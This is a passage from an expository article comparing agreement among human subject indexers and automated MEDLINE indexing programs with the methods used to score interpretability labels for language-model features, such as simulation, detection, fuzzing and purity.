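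Reich and Biever found that the American library and CAB assigned the same number of terms to relatively few articles, even though their averages across both journals were close (8.2 and 8.9 terms). Each difference in number lowered the highest possible consistency score for that article.

In contrast, *Inter‐indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales* reports that consistency in indexing pictures tended to be higher when indexers assigned more terms. Consistency ranged from 10.8 to 48.0 percent. The study was small and took place at a single institution, so the tendency may not mean much. But the indexers gave each picture only 3.8 terms on average, and both results could be right if the effect of adding terms depends on how many terms indexers start with.

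If a picture has four obvious subjects and two indexers each choose two of them at random, their average Hooper score is about 0.39. If they each choose three, it is about 0.63, because they have less room to choose differently. Once they have covered the obvious subjects, however, they have to take any further headings from a much longer list of minor ones, where they are less likely to make the same choices. Most journal articles have eight or ten headings each, which is probably past that point. This would fit Funk and Reid's finding that indexers agree less about peripheral points.

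### Vocabularies, definitions and experience

Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva tested whether a more elaborate vocabulary helps. They built three versions of a vocabulary for information science from the same set of terms. The simplest was a list of permitted terms, called descriptors, with pointers to them from their synonyms. A standard thesaurus added the relationships between broader and narrower terms, and an augmented thesaurus also defined every descriptor. Fifty-four students and nine professionals then indexed three abstracts, each person using one of the versions, which none of them had seen before. The results, which give half credit for near matches, were as follows:

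| Indexers | Descriptor list | Standard thesaurus | Thesaurus with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year students | 29.5% | 29.6% | 25.9% |
| Fourth-year students | 39.5% | 23.7% | 34.1% |
| Fifth-year students | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| Professionals | 55.7% | 31.3% | 23.7% |

Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva conclude that the plain list gives better consistency, though they call for more research. Overall consistency averaged 39.5 percent for the list, 29.8 percent for the thesaurus with definitions and 27.7 percent for the standard thesaurus. But much of the list's lead comes from the professionals' average of 55.7 percent, which is based on only nine comparisons, from three professionals and three abstracts. Among the students, the list averaged 34.2 percent, only slightly higher than the 31.9 percent for the thesaurus with definitions.

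The professionals were least consistent when they had definitions, though definitions might be expected to help people use terms alike. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva suggest that the professionals didn't know the tool, or that the definitions led them to set aside their existing ideas about what the terms meant. They report that an experiment by Michèle Hudon also found little benefit. Novice indexers who had definitions were no more consistent across all their descriptors than those with a standard thesaurus. For main descriptors alone, the definitions gave better results in seven of twelve documents, which is about what chance would produce.

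The same table gives mixed evidence on training. Professionals were more consistent than every group of students with the list and the standard thesaurus, but least consistent with the definitions. Students' consistency rose steadily with their year of study only in the version with definitions. Experience may well help people use a vocabulary they know. That advantage is presumably a large part of what makes MEDLINE's indexers professionals, but this experiment couldn't measure it because everyone was new to the vocabulary.

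Computer support may make indexers slightly more consistent. Mork and colleagues reproduce figures from a 1981 study by Marcetich and Schuyler, in which consistency for all headings except check tags was 39 percent for 50 articles in a "manual" condition and 43 percent for 50 in a "computer" condition. With samples of that size, the four-point difference could easily be chance.

Shortening the vocabulary doesn't seem to remove the disagreement either. In *Automatic Indexing*, Stevens describes a test from the 1960s in which people indexed about 20 documents with fewer than 100 permitted terms. If one person had given a document a term, there was a 58.4 percent chance that another person had given it the same term. For lists of equal length, this equals a Hooper score of about 41 percent, which is lower than Funk and Reid's score for all headings, even though MeSH has thousands of terms. The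 people in this test were the system's users and may have had less training than MEDLINE's indexers, so the comparison doesn't show that a long vocabulary is better.

Stevens also reports that when one person searched for a document by three terms they would have given it, another person's indexing included all three 26.4 percent of the time. If agreement on each term had been independent, the figure would have been about 20 percent (0.584 × 0.584 × 0.584). The higher figure suggests that agreement was concentrated in certain documents, with some easy to index and others confusing. An average for a whole collection can conceal these differences between documents.

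### Indexers who repeat their own work

Some of the disagreement between two indexers might be carelessness, in which case the same indexer would also choose different headings on another day. Comparing how often indexers agree with themselves and with each other can separate carelessness from differences between people. Hurwitz chose a second indexer with a similar subject background and similar experience. This matters because a chemist and a historian might disagree about a chapter only because one of them didn't understand it.

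Iivonen found that indexers agree more with themselves than with one another, both on which concepts to index and on which terms to use. So for both choices, a good deal of the disagreement between indexers isn't random.

Raya Fidel's research on searchers, which Iivonen's review also covers, found that they agreed more about easy requests than difficult ones. They also agreed with themselves more than with one another, and the gap was especially clear for difficult requests. An easy request more or less determines the search terms. When a request is difficult, people seem to fall back on habit, so each person chooses much the same terms twice, but the terms differ from person to person. If language models behave similarly, an explainer's agreement with itself is least informative for features that are hard to interpret.

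### When indexers choose their own words

Most of these studies gave indexers a list to choose from. Aslib, a British association for information specialists, used no list in its 1981 project "How do we index". Sixteen volunteers indexed material from the magazine *New Scientist* in their own words. According to Iivonen's review, their only instructions were to use no more than ten terms per article and to prefer separate simple terms that searchers could combine later.

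None of the most frequently used terms was used by all sixteen volunteers, and only one was used by fifteen. This result can't be compared directly with the figures for pairs of indexers, because complete agreement in a large group is rare even when any two members usually agree. For example, if each volunteer independently had a 90 percent chance of using an obvious term, the chance that all sixteen would use it is only about 19 percent (0.9 to the sixteenth power).

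The volunteers wrote short terms, so two of them could use the same word by chance. Explainers write whole sentences, so strict matching would give almost every pair of feature labels a score of zero, whereas it gives indexers low but usable scores.

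## Does agreement between indexers show that the indexing is good?

Two indexers can agree on every heading and still leave an article almost impossible to find, and they can disagree about half their headings without either making a mistake. Cooper (1969), in *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, concluded that consistency figures have little meaning as clues to quality, at least until someone works out how the two are related. Many researchers still expect more consistent indexing to be better, and there are decent arguments for this view.

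### Cooper's counterexample

People who compared indexing methods often assumed that a method's consistency was some indication of its quality. Cooper stated two hypotheses about the connection and showed with a single counterexample that both were invalid.

The following example, which is not Cooper's, shows how consistency can rise while searchers find less. Suppose a database has 100 articles about local anesthetics and the heart, 20 of which are about bupivacaine. Under one method, two indexers read only the titles, which all mention local anesthetics and the heart but never name the drug. Both indexers give every article the headings *Anesthetics, Local* and *Heart*, so Hooper's measure is 1. Under another method, they read the whole article. Both assign the same two headings and the name of the drug, and each adds two minor topics that the other leaves out. Hooper's measure is then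 3/(3 + 2 + 2), or 0.43.

Under the second method, a searcher who wants the bupivacaine articles can find all 20 and nothing else. Under the first, searching for *Bupivacaine* finds nothing, and searching for *Anesthetics, Local* finds all 100 articles, 80 of which are irrelevant. Switching from the second method to the first would more than double consistency but make the search much less precise.

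Hjørland's *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* gives much the same explanation of how indexing can be consistently bad. Indexers who have learned bad principles, such as relying too much on titles, tend to agree because they make the same mistakes.

Indexers can also be counted as agreeing when neither assigns any terms. In *Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*, Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues compared 97 pairs of duplicate records in a database of Latin American and Caribbean health literature. The average Hooper score was 36.6 percent for main headings and 49.6 percent for secondary terms, such as subheadings. But in 43 of the pairs neither indexer had assigned any secondary terms, which the researchers counted as perfect agreement. In the other 54 pairs, the average for secondary terms was 9.5 percent. The researchers point out that the 49.6 percent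 average mostly reflects how rarely indexers used secondary terms.

Cooper didn't conclude that consistency and quality are unrelated, only that the relationship is subtle and that nobody had derived the equations for it. In one simple case, the equation is easy to derive. Suppose an article has $T$ right headings and indexers never assign a wrong one. Each indexer includes each right heading with probability $p$, independently of the other indexer. On average, each indexer then assigns $pT$ headings and the two share $p^2T$, so over many such articles Rolling's measure is

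$$R = \frac{2p^2T}{pT + pT} = p$$

In this case, consistency equals the share of the right headings that each indexer finds. MEDLINE's Hooper score of 48.2 percent for main headings converts to a Rolling score of about 65 percent, so each indexer would have found roughly two-thirds of the right headings.

Suppose that the indexers can read only abstracts, and that a third of the right headings concern details that abstracts leave out, so neither indexer assigns them. Rolling's measure is still $p$, because it depends only on headings that at least one indexer used, but each indexer now finds only two-thirds as many of the right headings as before. Omissions lower consistency only when they differ between indexers, and wrong headings that both indexers assign raise it.

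### Why consistency might still be a clue

According to Moreno Fernández and colleagues, most researchers in the field accept that consistency is associated with good indexing, and that good indexing makes searches work better. The most convincing reason is that a searcher, much like a second indexer, has to decide which heading fits a subject, and the search succeeds only if the first indexer chose the same heading. If two trained indexers with the same manual can't predict each other's headings, a searcher probably can't either.

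Disagreement can therefore harm searches even when every heading is right. Suppose half of the articles about when to plant a crop are under *planting date* and half are under *sowing date*. A searcher who tries only one term finds half of the articles and may not realize there are more. Reich and Biever, whose two databases differed over this pair of terms, concluded that searchers often need broad strategies to find enough. Broad strategies also bring in more irrelevant articles, so low consistency also wastes searchers' time.

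Some direct evidence links consistency to retrieval effectiveness. Later researchers cite Leonard's 1975 doctoral thesis, which studied MEDLINE articles, as showing that the two rise together. But this correlation is compatible with Cooper's counterexample. Some documents have an obvious subject with an obvious name, so indexers agree about them and searchers find them easily, while other documents confuse everyone. Consistency and search success would then rise together across documents, even if a new rule that made indexers more consistent did nothing for searchers.

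In the 1981 paper that introduced Rolling's measure, Rolling distinguished the quality of indexing from its effectiveness. Quality means that the headings represent the document accurately, and effectiveness means that searches find the document whenever it is relevant. Both are slow and expensive to measure, so database producers prefer to measure consistency. Rolling assessed how valid this substitution is in different settings. The equation above suggests that the substitution is safest when indexers mostly make independent errors, and least safe when they all work from the same incomplete material or follow the same bad rule.

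Consistency would also be more informative if most headings were plainly right or wrong, since a disagreement would then usually mean that someone had made a mistake. Svenonius and McGarry tested a version of this idea in a 1993 study. According to *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, they hypothesized that there is a "clear-cut right and wrong" in assigning Library of Congress headings at least 80 percent of the time. They found that catalogers could assign headings objectively, and recommended better cross-references between headings, more notes explaining what each heading covers, and better training to make catalogers more consistent.

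Their conclusion is easier to accept for single headings than for whole lists. Two catalogers can agree that a heading fits and still produce different records, because only one thinks it is important enough to include.

### Accepting a heading and choosing it

Pouliquen, Steinberger and Ignat, in *Automatic Annotation of Multilingual Text Collections with a Conceptual Thesaurus*, provide good evidence that indexers who disagree may both be doing acceptable work. They built a program to assign headings from Eurovoc, a list of about 6,000 headings that the European Parliament and other institutions use for their documents. To find out the best such a program could do, they had professional indexers judge the headings that earlier human indexers had assigned. One evaluator worked on 162 English texts and the other on 98 Spanish texts. Neither knew which headings came from people and which from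 the program.

The English evaluator rated 74 percent of the earlier indexers' headings as good, and the Spanish evaluator 84 percent. They rated another 4 and 3 percent, respectively, as nearly right, meaning that a broader or narrower heading would have been better. They did not accept the remaining 22 and 13 percent, so the earlier indexers had made some mistakes, or at least choices that another professional wouldn't defend.

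These percentages are much higher than most consistency figures, but the evaluators also accepted many headings that the earlier indexers hadn't used. The English evaluator accepted 8.15 headings per text on average, whereas the English collection as a whole had an average of 5.65. If 78 percent of those 5.65 were acceptable, that makes about 4.4 headings, or just over half of the 8.15. Treating the evaluator's accepted headings as a second indexer's list gives

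$$H = \frac{4.4}{5.65 + 8.15 - 4.4} = 0.47$$

An acceptance rate of 78 percent is compatible with a Hooper score of about 47 percent, close to the score for MEDLINE's main headings. This is approximate, because the 162 texts may not have had exactly the average number of headings.

Accepting a heading is easier than choosing it, because a reviewer only has to recognize that the heading fits, while an indexer has to think of it, prefer it to its near-synonyms and decide that it belongs on a short list. A reviewer can accept both *planting date* and *sowing date*, where an indexer would normally pick one. Reviewers also vary in how generous they are. The Spanish evaluator accepted 11.6 headings per text, which Pouliquen and colleagues attributed partly to a difference in style.

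They nevertheless treat their 74 and 84 percent as agreement between indexers, and say these figures confirm earlier studies that found overlap of 20 to 80 percent. This equates two different quantities if the indexers in those studies chose their headings independently, as indexers do in most consistency studies.

About 46 percent of the first six headings that the program suggested for Spanish texts matched the earlier indexers' choices. But the Spanish evaluator, working on a smaller set of texts, accepted 82 percent of the first five headings and 75 percent of the first eight. Anyone who had used the earlier indexing as an answer key would have thought the program much worse than it was.

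### A program that matched the indexers

The National Library of Medicine's experience with automation shows how agreement with human indexers can mislead in the other direction. Its recommendation program, the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), began suggesting headings to MEDLINE indexers in 2002. By 2014, the indexers consulted it for 62 percent of articles. In 230 "first-line" journals, MTI's list served as the initial indexing, and a person then added missing headings and removed wrong ones.

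Mork and colleagues compared the program's headings with the final human indexing for 2014. For main headings, the Hooper score was 35.2 percent over all the articles and 48.9 percent in the first-line journals. Funk and Reid had found a score of 48.2 percent between two human indexers, so in the first-line journals the program's headings seemed to match the indexers' headings as well as one indexer's matched another's.

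That comparison makes the program look better than it is. The library had picked the first-line journals because MTI did well on them. The indexers also started from MTI's list, so a heading they found merely acceptable could stay in the record and count as a match. Contract indexers were paid by the article, which may have discouraged them from replacing an acceptable heading with a slightly better one.

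A 2014 competition gives some idea of the size of the effect. On articles from outside the first-line program, the first-line version of MTI had F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.58, compared with 0.70 for journals in the program. Some of the gap comes from the choice of journals and some from indexers starting with MTI's suggestions, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

The version that took over MEDLINE indexing in April 2022 was called MTIA. In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) examined whether its headings covered the articles' main topics. They drew 998 records from February and March 2023 that no human indexer had revised, and excluded 287 that had too little information or fell outside the clinical health sciences.

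Two librarians assessed each of the other 711 records. Before seeing the headings, each librarian read the title and abstract and wrote down the concepts they would use to search for the article. They then looked at the headings and judged whether these covered the concepts. When the two librarians disagreed, two of the researchers discussed the record and settled it.

The headings were adequate in 53 percent of the records and deficient in 47 percent. Of the 334 deficient records, 307 lacked a heading for a significant concept. For example, an article on flu vaccination after cardiovascular events in Canada had no heading for cardiovascular disease. An article about an educational video on chronic urticaria, a skin condition, had no heading for patient education but did have *Copper*, probably because its authors abbreviated the condition to CU.

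Comparing this 47 percent with the 48.9 percent from 2014 doesn't show that the program became worse or that the earlier figure hid its failures. The studies tested different versions of the program on different journals and scored them differently. The Hooper score gives credit for each matching heading, whereas the librarians failed a whole record if one main concept was missing. A program can therefore cover most concepts and still fail nearly half of its records. If every article had three main concepts and the program covered each one independently 81 percent of the time, only 53 percent of the records would pass (0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81).

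Amar-Zifkin and colleagues also warn against reading their study as a comparison with human indexing. They didn't test human-indexed records in the same way, so nobody knows how many would have failed. The number could be substantial, though Funk and Reid found that indexers agree more about central concepts, which suggests that human indexers would miss fewer of them. The librarians weren't trained indexers, and the researchers didn't check whether the two librarians assigned to a record had written down the same concepts.

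### The program that replaced it

Another program, MTIX, replaced MTIA in April 2024. MTIA used a dictionary of trigger phrases and hand-written rules, while MTIX is a neural network trained on millions of records published between 2007 and 2022. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024), MTIX's F1 score against human indexing was 0.74 on about 40,000 records, compared with 0.58 for MTIA.

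An F1 score of 0.74 converts to a Hooper score of about 59 percent, higher than the 55.4 percent that pairs of indexers reached in Funk and Reid's study. The two figures cover somewhat different kinds of headings, but a program can match an indexer better than another indexer would. If indexers include a debatable heading 60 percent of the time, two of them working independently will make the same decision about it on 52 percent of articles, by the same arithmetic as for *Humans*. A program that always includes the heading will match either of them 60 percent of the time. It gains this advantage by making the more common choice, which may not be the best one for searchers.

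The National Library of Medicine (2024) doesn't regard its indexers' work as a gold standard. In a public briefing on MTIX, its staff noted that two indexers often differ, and that some mismatches do more harm than others. For an article about hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the general term "cardiomyopathy" is too broad but still relevant, while "cardiac arrhythmias" is wrong. An F1 score penalizes both errors in the same way.

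The library therefore had indexers examine every difference between MTIX's headings and the original ones for 185 articles. They judged almost two-thirds of MTIX's extra headings to be as good as something in the original indexing, or better. About another quarter were partly right, and only 12 percent were true errors. MTIX came off worse on the headings it had left out, as almost two-thirds of these were concepts that it had really missed. The library then recalculated the scores:

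| Scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original indexing as the key | 72% | 67% | 69% |
| Equal or better headings count as correct | 88% | 69% | 78% |
| Partly right headings also get partial credit | 92% | 70% | 80% |

The indexers were again accepting headings rather than choosing them, and this time they must have known which ones came from the program. They also reviewed only the differences between MTIX and the original indexer, so they weren't shown any concept that both had overlooked. This gap is serious because MTIX learned from human indexing and may have learned to overlook the same things.

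### Judging headings by what searchers find

Finding omissions that two sets of headings share requires testing the headings against something else. A feature label can be tested by how well it predicts where the feature responds. For subject headings, the test is whether searchers find what they need, and librarians have used it to try to judge the quality of MEDLINE's automated indexing.

In *Still a filtering failure?*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026) examined a filter that medical reviewers often use to exclude animal studies. It discards every record that has a heading for animals but not the heading *Humans*. If an article reports both an experiment on mice and a study of patients, but its record has only the animal heading, a reviewer who uses the filter won't see it.

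Askin and colleagues screened 2,285 records from May to December 2024 that MTIX had indexed automatically and the filter had discarded, and found that 25 (1.1 percent) were human studies. In their earlier work, the figure was 4.2 percent for records indexed by MTIA and 2.2 percent for those indexed by people. MTIX therefore did better than people on this test. For all three, records were most often wrongly discarded because the article described more than one study, at least one of them on humans.

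The result is encouraging but narrow. *Humans* is one of the headings that MTIX assigns most accurately, with an F1 score of 96 percent, so the test is weak evidence that the program recognizes an article's subject. The percentages also cover only the records that the filter discarded, so they don't show what share of all human studies a reviewer would lose.

Similar evidence comes from figurative language. In *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, Wilson (2025) found 135 wrong uses of *Malus*, the heading for apples, in 1,705 records. Only 82 of the records came from MTIX, and all 82 were correct, so earlier programs made the errors, and Giustini and colleagues are mistaken in attributing them to MTIX. About 5 percent of the sampled records published in 2023 and 2024 were wrong. If MTIX had made errors at that rate, the chance of finding none in 82 records would be only about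 1.5 percent. But Wilson looked only at records that had the heading, so the count can't show whether MTIX failed to assign it to others that needed it.

Wilson also describes an editorial called "Tackling Metastasis" that automatic indexing had placed under *Football* and *Athletic Performance*, with no heading for cancer. The editorial would therefore turn up in searches about football and be missing from searches about cancer. A consistency score would include several mismatches here, but would count them the same as disagreements about which minor topics to include.

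Searchers also care about speed, which consistency scores don't measure. According to the National Library of Medicine, the indexing backlog once exceeded 850,000 articles, and articles typically waited one to three months before full automation but now wait a day. For someone searching by headings, an imperfectly indexed article may well be more useful than one that has no headings yet.

Human review removes only some of the remaining errors. The NLM Technical Bulletin reports that people also review roughly one-third of automatically indexed articles. The library selects these articles largely by type and topic, such as clinical trials and research on genes, so this share isn't an error rate. According to a mailing-list message cited by Askin and colleagues, reviewers leave headings in place unless they are sure the headings are wrong, and generally add missing headings only within a narrow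 set. The reviewed records will therefore agree closely with the program's output, whatever its quality, and most of its omissions will remain.

It is still unclear how often MTIX misses an article's main concepts. In *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) announced a study that repeats the 2023 assessment on MTIX's records, but the results are not yet available. This time, the librarians who screen a record will first agree on the concepts that a searcher would use, and the researchers will then compare those concepts with the headings. Without that agreement, a record could pass or fail depending on which librarian read it.

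## How are feature labels tested against the features they describe?

Researchers can test a feature label against a record of the feature's activity, much as librarians can test subject headings by what searchers find. They compare a scorer's predictions based on the label with what the feature did, so they don't need a second label. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead counted a new label as good if a judge model found that it agreed with an existing one. They acknowledge that this agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, because the existing labels were inferred from examples.

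### Predicting where a feature responds

The oldest of the common tests is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for labels of neurons, the basic units of a language model. The scorer receives a label and a passage, and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token (a word or word fragment). The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $p_i$ and the actual activations $a_i$:

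$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it.

In the sentence "My freind moved to a new adress", with each word counted as one token, the misspelling feature might have an activation of 8 on "freind", 6 on "adress" and 0 on the other words. A scorer given the label "misspelled words" might predict 10 for both misspellings and 0 for the other words, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations would be 0.99. A scorer given the label "words with *i* and *e* swapped" would predict 10 only for "freind", and the correlation would be 0.76.

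Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two tests that take less, detection and fuzzing, in which the scorer only answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer receives the label and five passages in random order, and marks each passage 1 for a match with the label or 0 for no match. The main experiments tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. The score can be the share of correct answers. Van der Ben and colleagues instead use the AUC, the chance that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either measure.

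Fuzzing works the same way, except that some of the words in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether all the marked words fit the label. If only some of them fit, the passage should get a 0, as it would if both "freind" and "moved" were marked.

The same label can do well on one test and badly on another. One feature in the study responded to the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because", and its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, since the scorer could see that the marked word was such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because many passages contain a linking verb and the label doesn't specify which ones the feature responds to. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognize a web address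 but couldn't tell which part of it the feature responded to.

Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. This makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both test labels on individual tokens. People also rated how well 81 labels described passages, and their ratings correlated best with fuzzing (0.69), then simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

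A fourth test resembles a library search. The label is the query, and a small embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare, ranks passages by their similarity to it. The score is high if the activating passages rank above the others. The test takes very little compute, but its scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings (0.32).

### Purity, and writing new text from a label

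A label may describe one of the things a feature responds to and leave out the rest. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measure this with a score called purity. They take 500 sentences for each feature, 50 from those with the highest activations and 450 from lower ranges. The scorer rates each sentence 0 if it doesn't express what the label describes, 1 if it partly does and 2 if it clearly does. Puri and colleagues discard the 1s, rank the other sentences by activation, and calculate the average precision:

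$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At each point $j$ in the ranking, $p_j$ is the share of sentences so far that fit the label, and $r_j$ is the share of the fitting sentences that have appeared so far. Suppose the label is "court citations" and three of six sentences fit it. If those three have the highest activations, purity is 1. If the feature responds just as strongly to baseball scores, the citations might come second, fourth and sixth. Half of the sentences so far would fit at each of those points, so purity would be 0.5.

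Puri and colleagues use the same ratings to calculate a second score, responsiveness, which measures how well the feature's activation separates sentences that fit the label from those that don't. For a third score, clarity, a model writes new passages from the label alone, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more strongly than ordinary sentences do. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but had the label "belt". Its purity and responsiveness were high, but its clarity was low because most sentences a model writes about belts don't use the idiom.

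Puri and colleagues examined published labels for neurons in a Llama model and found that many had good simulation scores but low purity. The 10 percent of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. The explainer that wrote the labels had learned from labels selected for their simulation scores, so it had probably learned to write labels that do well on that test in particular.

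### Changing the feature and observing the output

All of these tests ask what makes a feature respond. Researchers can also change a feature's activation while the model is writing and see what happens to the text. *FADE* calls its version of this test faithfulness. The model continues 50 passages for 30 tokens each, under several settings that turn the feature off, strengthen it or reverse its sign. A scorer then judges how many continuations express what the label describes. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share under any setting, the score is

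$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1-R_0}$$

or zero if no setting increases the share. For example, if 10 percent of the continuations mention court cases with the feature off and 40 percent do under the best setting, faithfulness is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33.

In one comparison, average scores were low, at about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons. The formula uses the best of several settings and can't fall below zero, so random variation can only raise the score. It also adds nothing to the score when a feature suppresses a topic. A low score therefore doesn't show that the label is wrong about what activates the feature.

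The intervention test in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* measures how much more probability the scorer assigns to the label after reading text the model wrote with the feature strengthened than after reading text it wrote normally. Very strong interventions can make any model repeat itself, which is easy to describe but not very informative, so the researchers compare interventions of equal strength. Strengthening one feature made the model write words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the passages that activated it had no simple pattern except that such a word was likely to come next.

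On average, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that appear uninterpretable may just need a label that describes their effect on the output. Puri and colleagues also found that labels made from the words a feature promotes had higher faithfulness (0.29 compared with 0.21) but lower clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57) than labels made from activating passages. It matters whether a label is meant to describe what activates a feature or how the feature affects the output, because it can be right about only one of these.

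### A label that is too broad

Suppose a feature responds to court citations, such as "410 U.S. 113", and an explainer labels it "legal text". A scorer with this label accepts 48 of 50 activating passages and 2 of 50 random ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{48}{50}+\frac{48}{50}\right) = 0.96$$

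Now replace the random passages with legal passages that contain no citations. The scorer accepts 45 of these 50, as it should given the label, and rejects only 5:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{48}{50}+\frac{5}{50}\right) = 0.53$$

The label and the feature haven't changed, but the score has fallen almost to chance. The first test showed that the feature has something to do with law, but the second showed that the label can't be used to tell which legal passages activate it.

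Most features respond to less than 0.1 percent of text, so random passages are nearly always about something else and are too easy to reject. Even a scorer that accepts 96 percent of activating passages and rejects 96 percent of the others does much worse when the passages appear in realistic proportions. If the feature responds to 100 passages in 100,000, the scorer will accept 96 of those and 3,996 that don't activate the feature. Only about 2 percent of the passages it accepts activate the feature, and F1 is 0.05.

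In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a feature in the model Qwen3-4b whose published label was about English negative contractions with "n't". The feature responded to "can't" but not to sentences with "won't" or "don't". Their system writes several candidate labels for each feature, composes test sentences for each label, measures the feature's activation on those sentences, and revises or rejects the labels that fail.

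Han and colleagues scored labels by how often new text written from them activated the feature. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the published labels scored 0.12 and the revised labels 0.67. When the labels were used to predict activations in existing text, the scores were 0.52 and 0.68. The revised labels had an advantage on the first score because the system had refined them with a similar test. The study also included only ten features per layer. But the published labels' scores of 0.12 and 0.52 suggest that many weren't precise enough about what activates the feature.

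Labels can also be too narrow, particularly if the explainer receives only the passages with the highest activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, an explainer given only such passages labeled one feature as buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When it was given passages from the whole activation range, it added words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature about food, however, the wider sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the label from the top passages scored 0.89.

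### Which formulas detect a bad label

The formula used to calculate a test's score also affects whether the test can detect that a label is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that almost all existing tests of what activates a unit (a neuron or a feature) have the same structure. Each test records how strongly the unit responded to each input and how well each input fits the label, then uses a formula to compare the two lists. The researchers examined 18 such formulas.

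In their introductory example, a unit that responds to pets is tested on six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits all three pictures that activate the unit, so its recall is 1, the same as for the correct label "pet". Recall alone therefore can't detect a label that is too broad. Precision alone can't detect one that is too narrow, because "dog" fits only pictures that activate the unit and so has a precision of 1, as "pet" does. Intersection over union, which is the same measure as Hooper's, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

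Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with the inputs that fit the correct label and randomly removes half of them, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds other inputs until the number has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. They counted how often it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, using real units from vision and language models and also simulated units whose activity matched a concept perfectly. A formula passed if the score fell for more than 90 percent of units in all the tests. The results for real units included:

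| Formula | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
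| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| F1 (Rolling's measure) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Intersection over union (Hooper's measure) | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Most of the failures come from units that rarely respond. Suppose a unit responds to 100 of 100,000 inputs and the label fits exactly those 100. If the label is changed to fit 100 more inputs, it is wrong about only 100 of the other 99,900, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, because the unit responds to only half of the inputs that fit the label. SAE features are designed to respond rarely, so this weakness affects them more than most units.

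The usual versions of simulation and detection each fail at least one of the checks. Simulation normally uses a top-and-random sample, in which half of the passages have the highest activations and the rest are random. The correlation passes both checks on a uniform sample but not on this one. Detection usually measures accuracy on equal numbers of activating and random passages, which amounts to balanced accuracy and fails the extra labels test.

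Purity, which ranks inputs by activation, does better. It appears to match a formula that Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUPRC. They consider that formula borderline because it passed on real units but narrowly missed the threshold in one of the simulated tests (89.5 percent).

Switching to a uniform sample is difficult for rare features. If a feature responds to one passage in a thousand, the scorer would have to read about 50,000 uniformly sampled passages to see 50 that activate it. Researchers oversample activating passages to avoid this much reading. They can also detect overly broad labels with less reading by choosing non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones, as in the example of the legal passages.

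The checks are only a minimum standard, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the formulas on units whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They measured how reliably each formula scored correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best (0.88), and correlation with a top-and-random sample was among the worst (0.66). F1 (0.81) was only slightly better than balanced accuracy (0.80). Most of the incorrect labels were probably for quite different things, and balanced accuracy can easily detect such errors.

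### Two explainers that test each other's labels

If the same model writes and scores a label, the score may rest on an interpretation of the wording that other readers wouldn't share. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by having Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B score each other's labels. They used SAE features from eight language models, taking from each a random sample of 100 features and the 100 whose removal most damaged the model's predictions.

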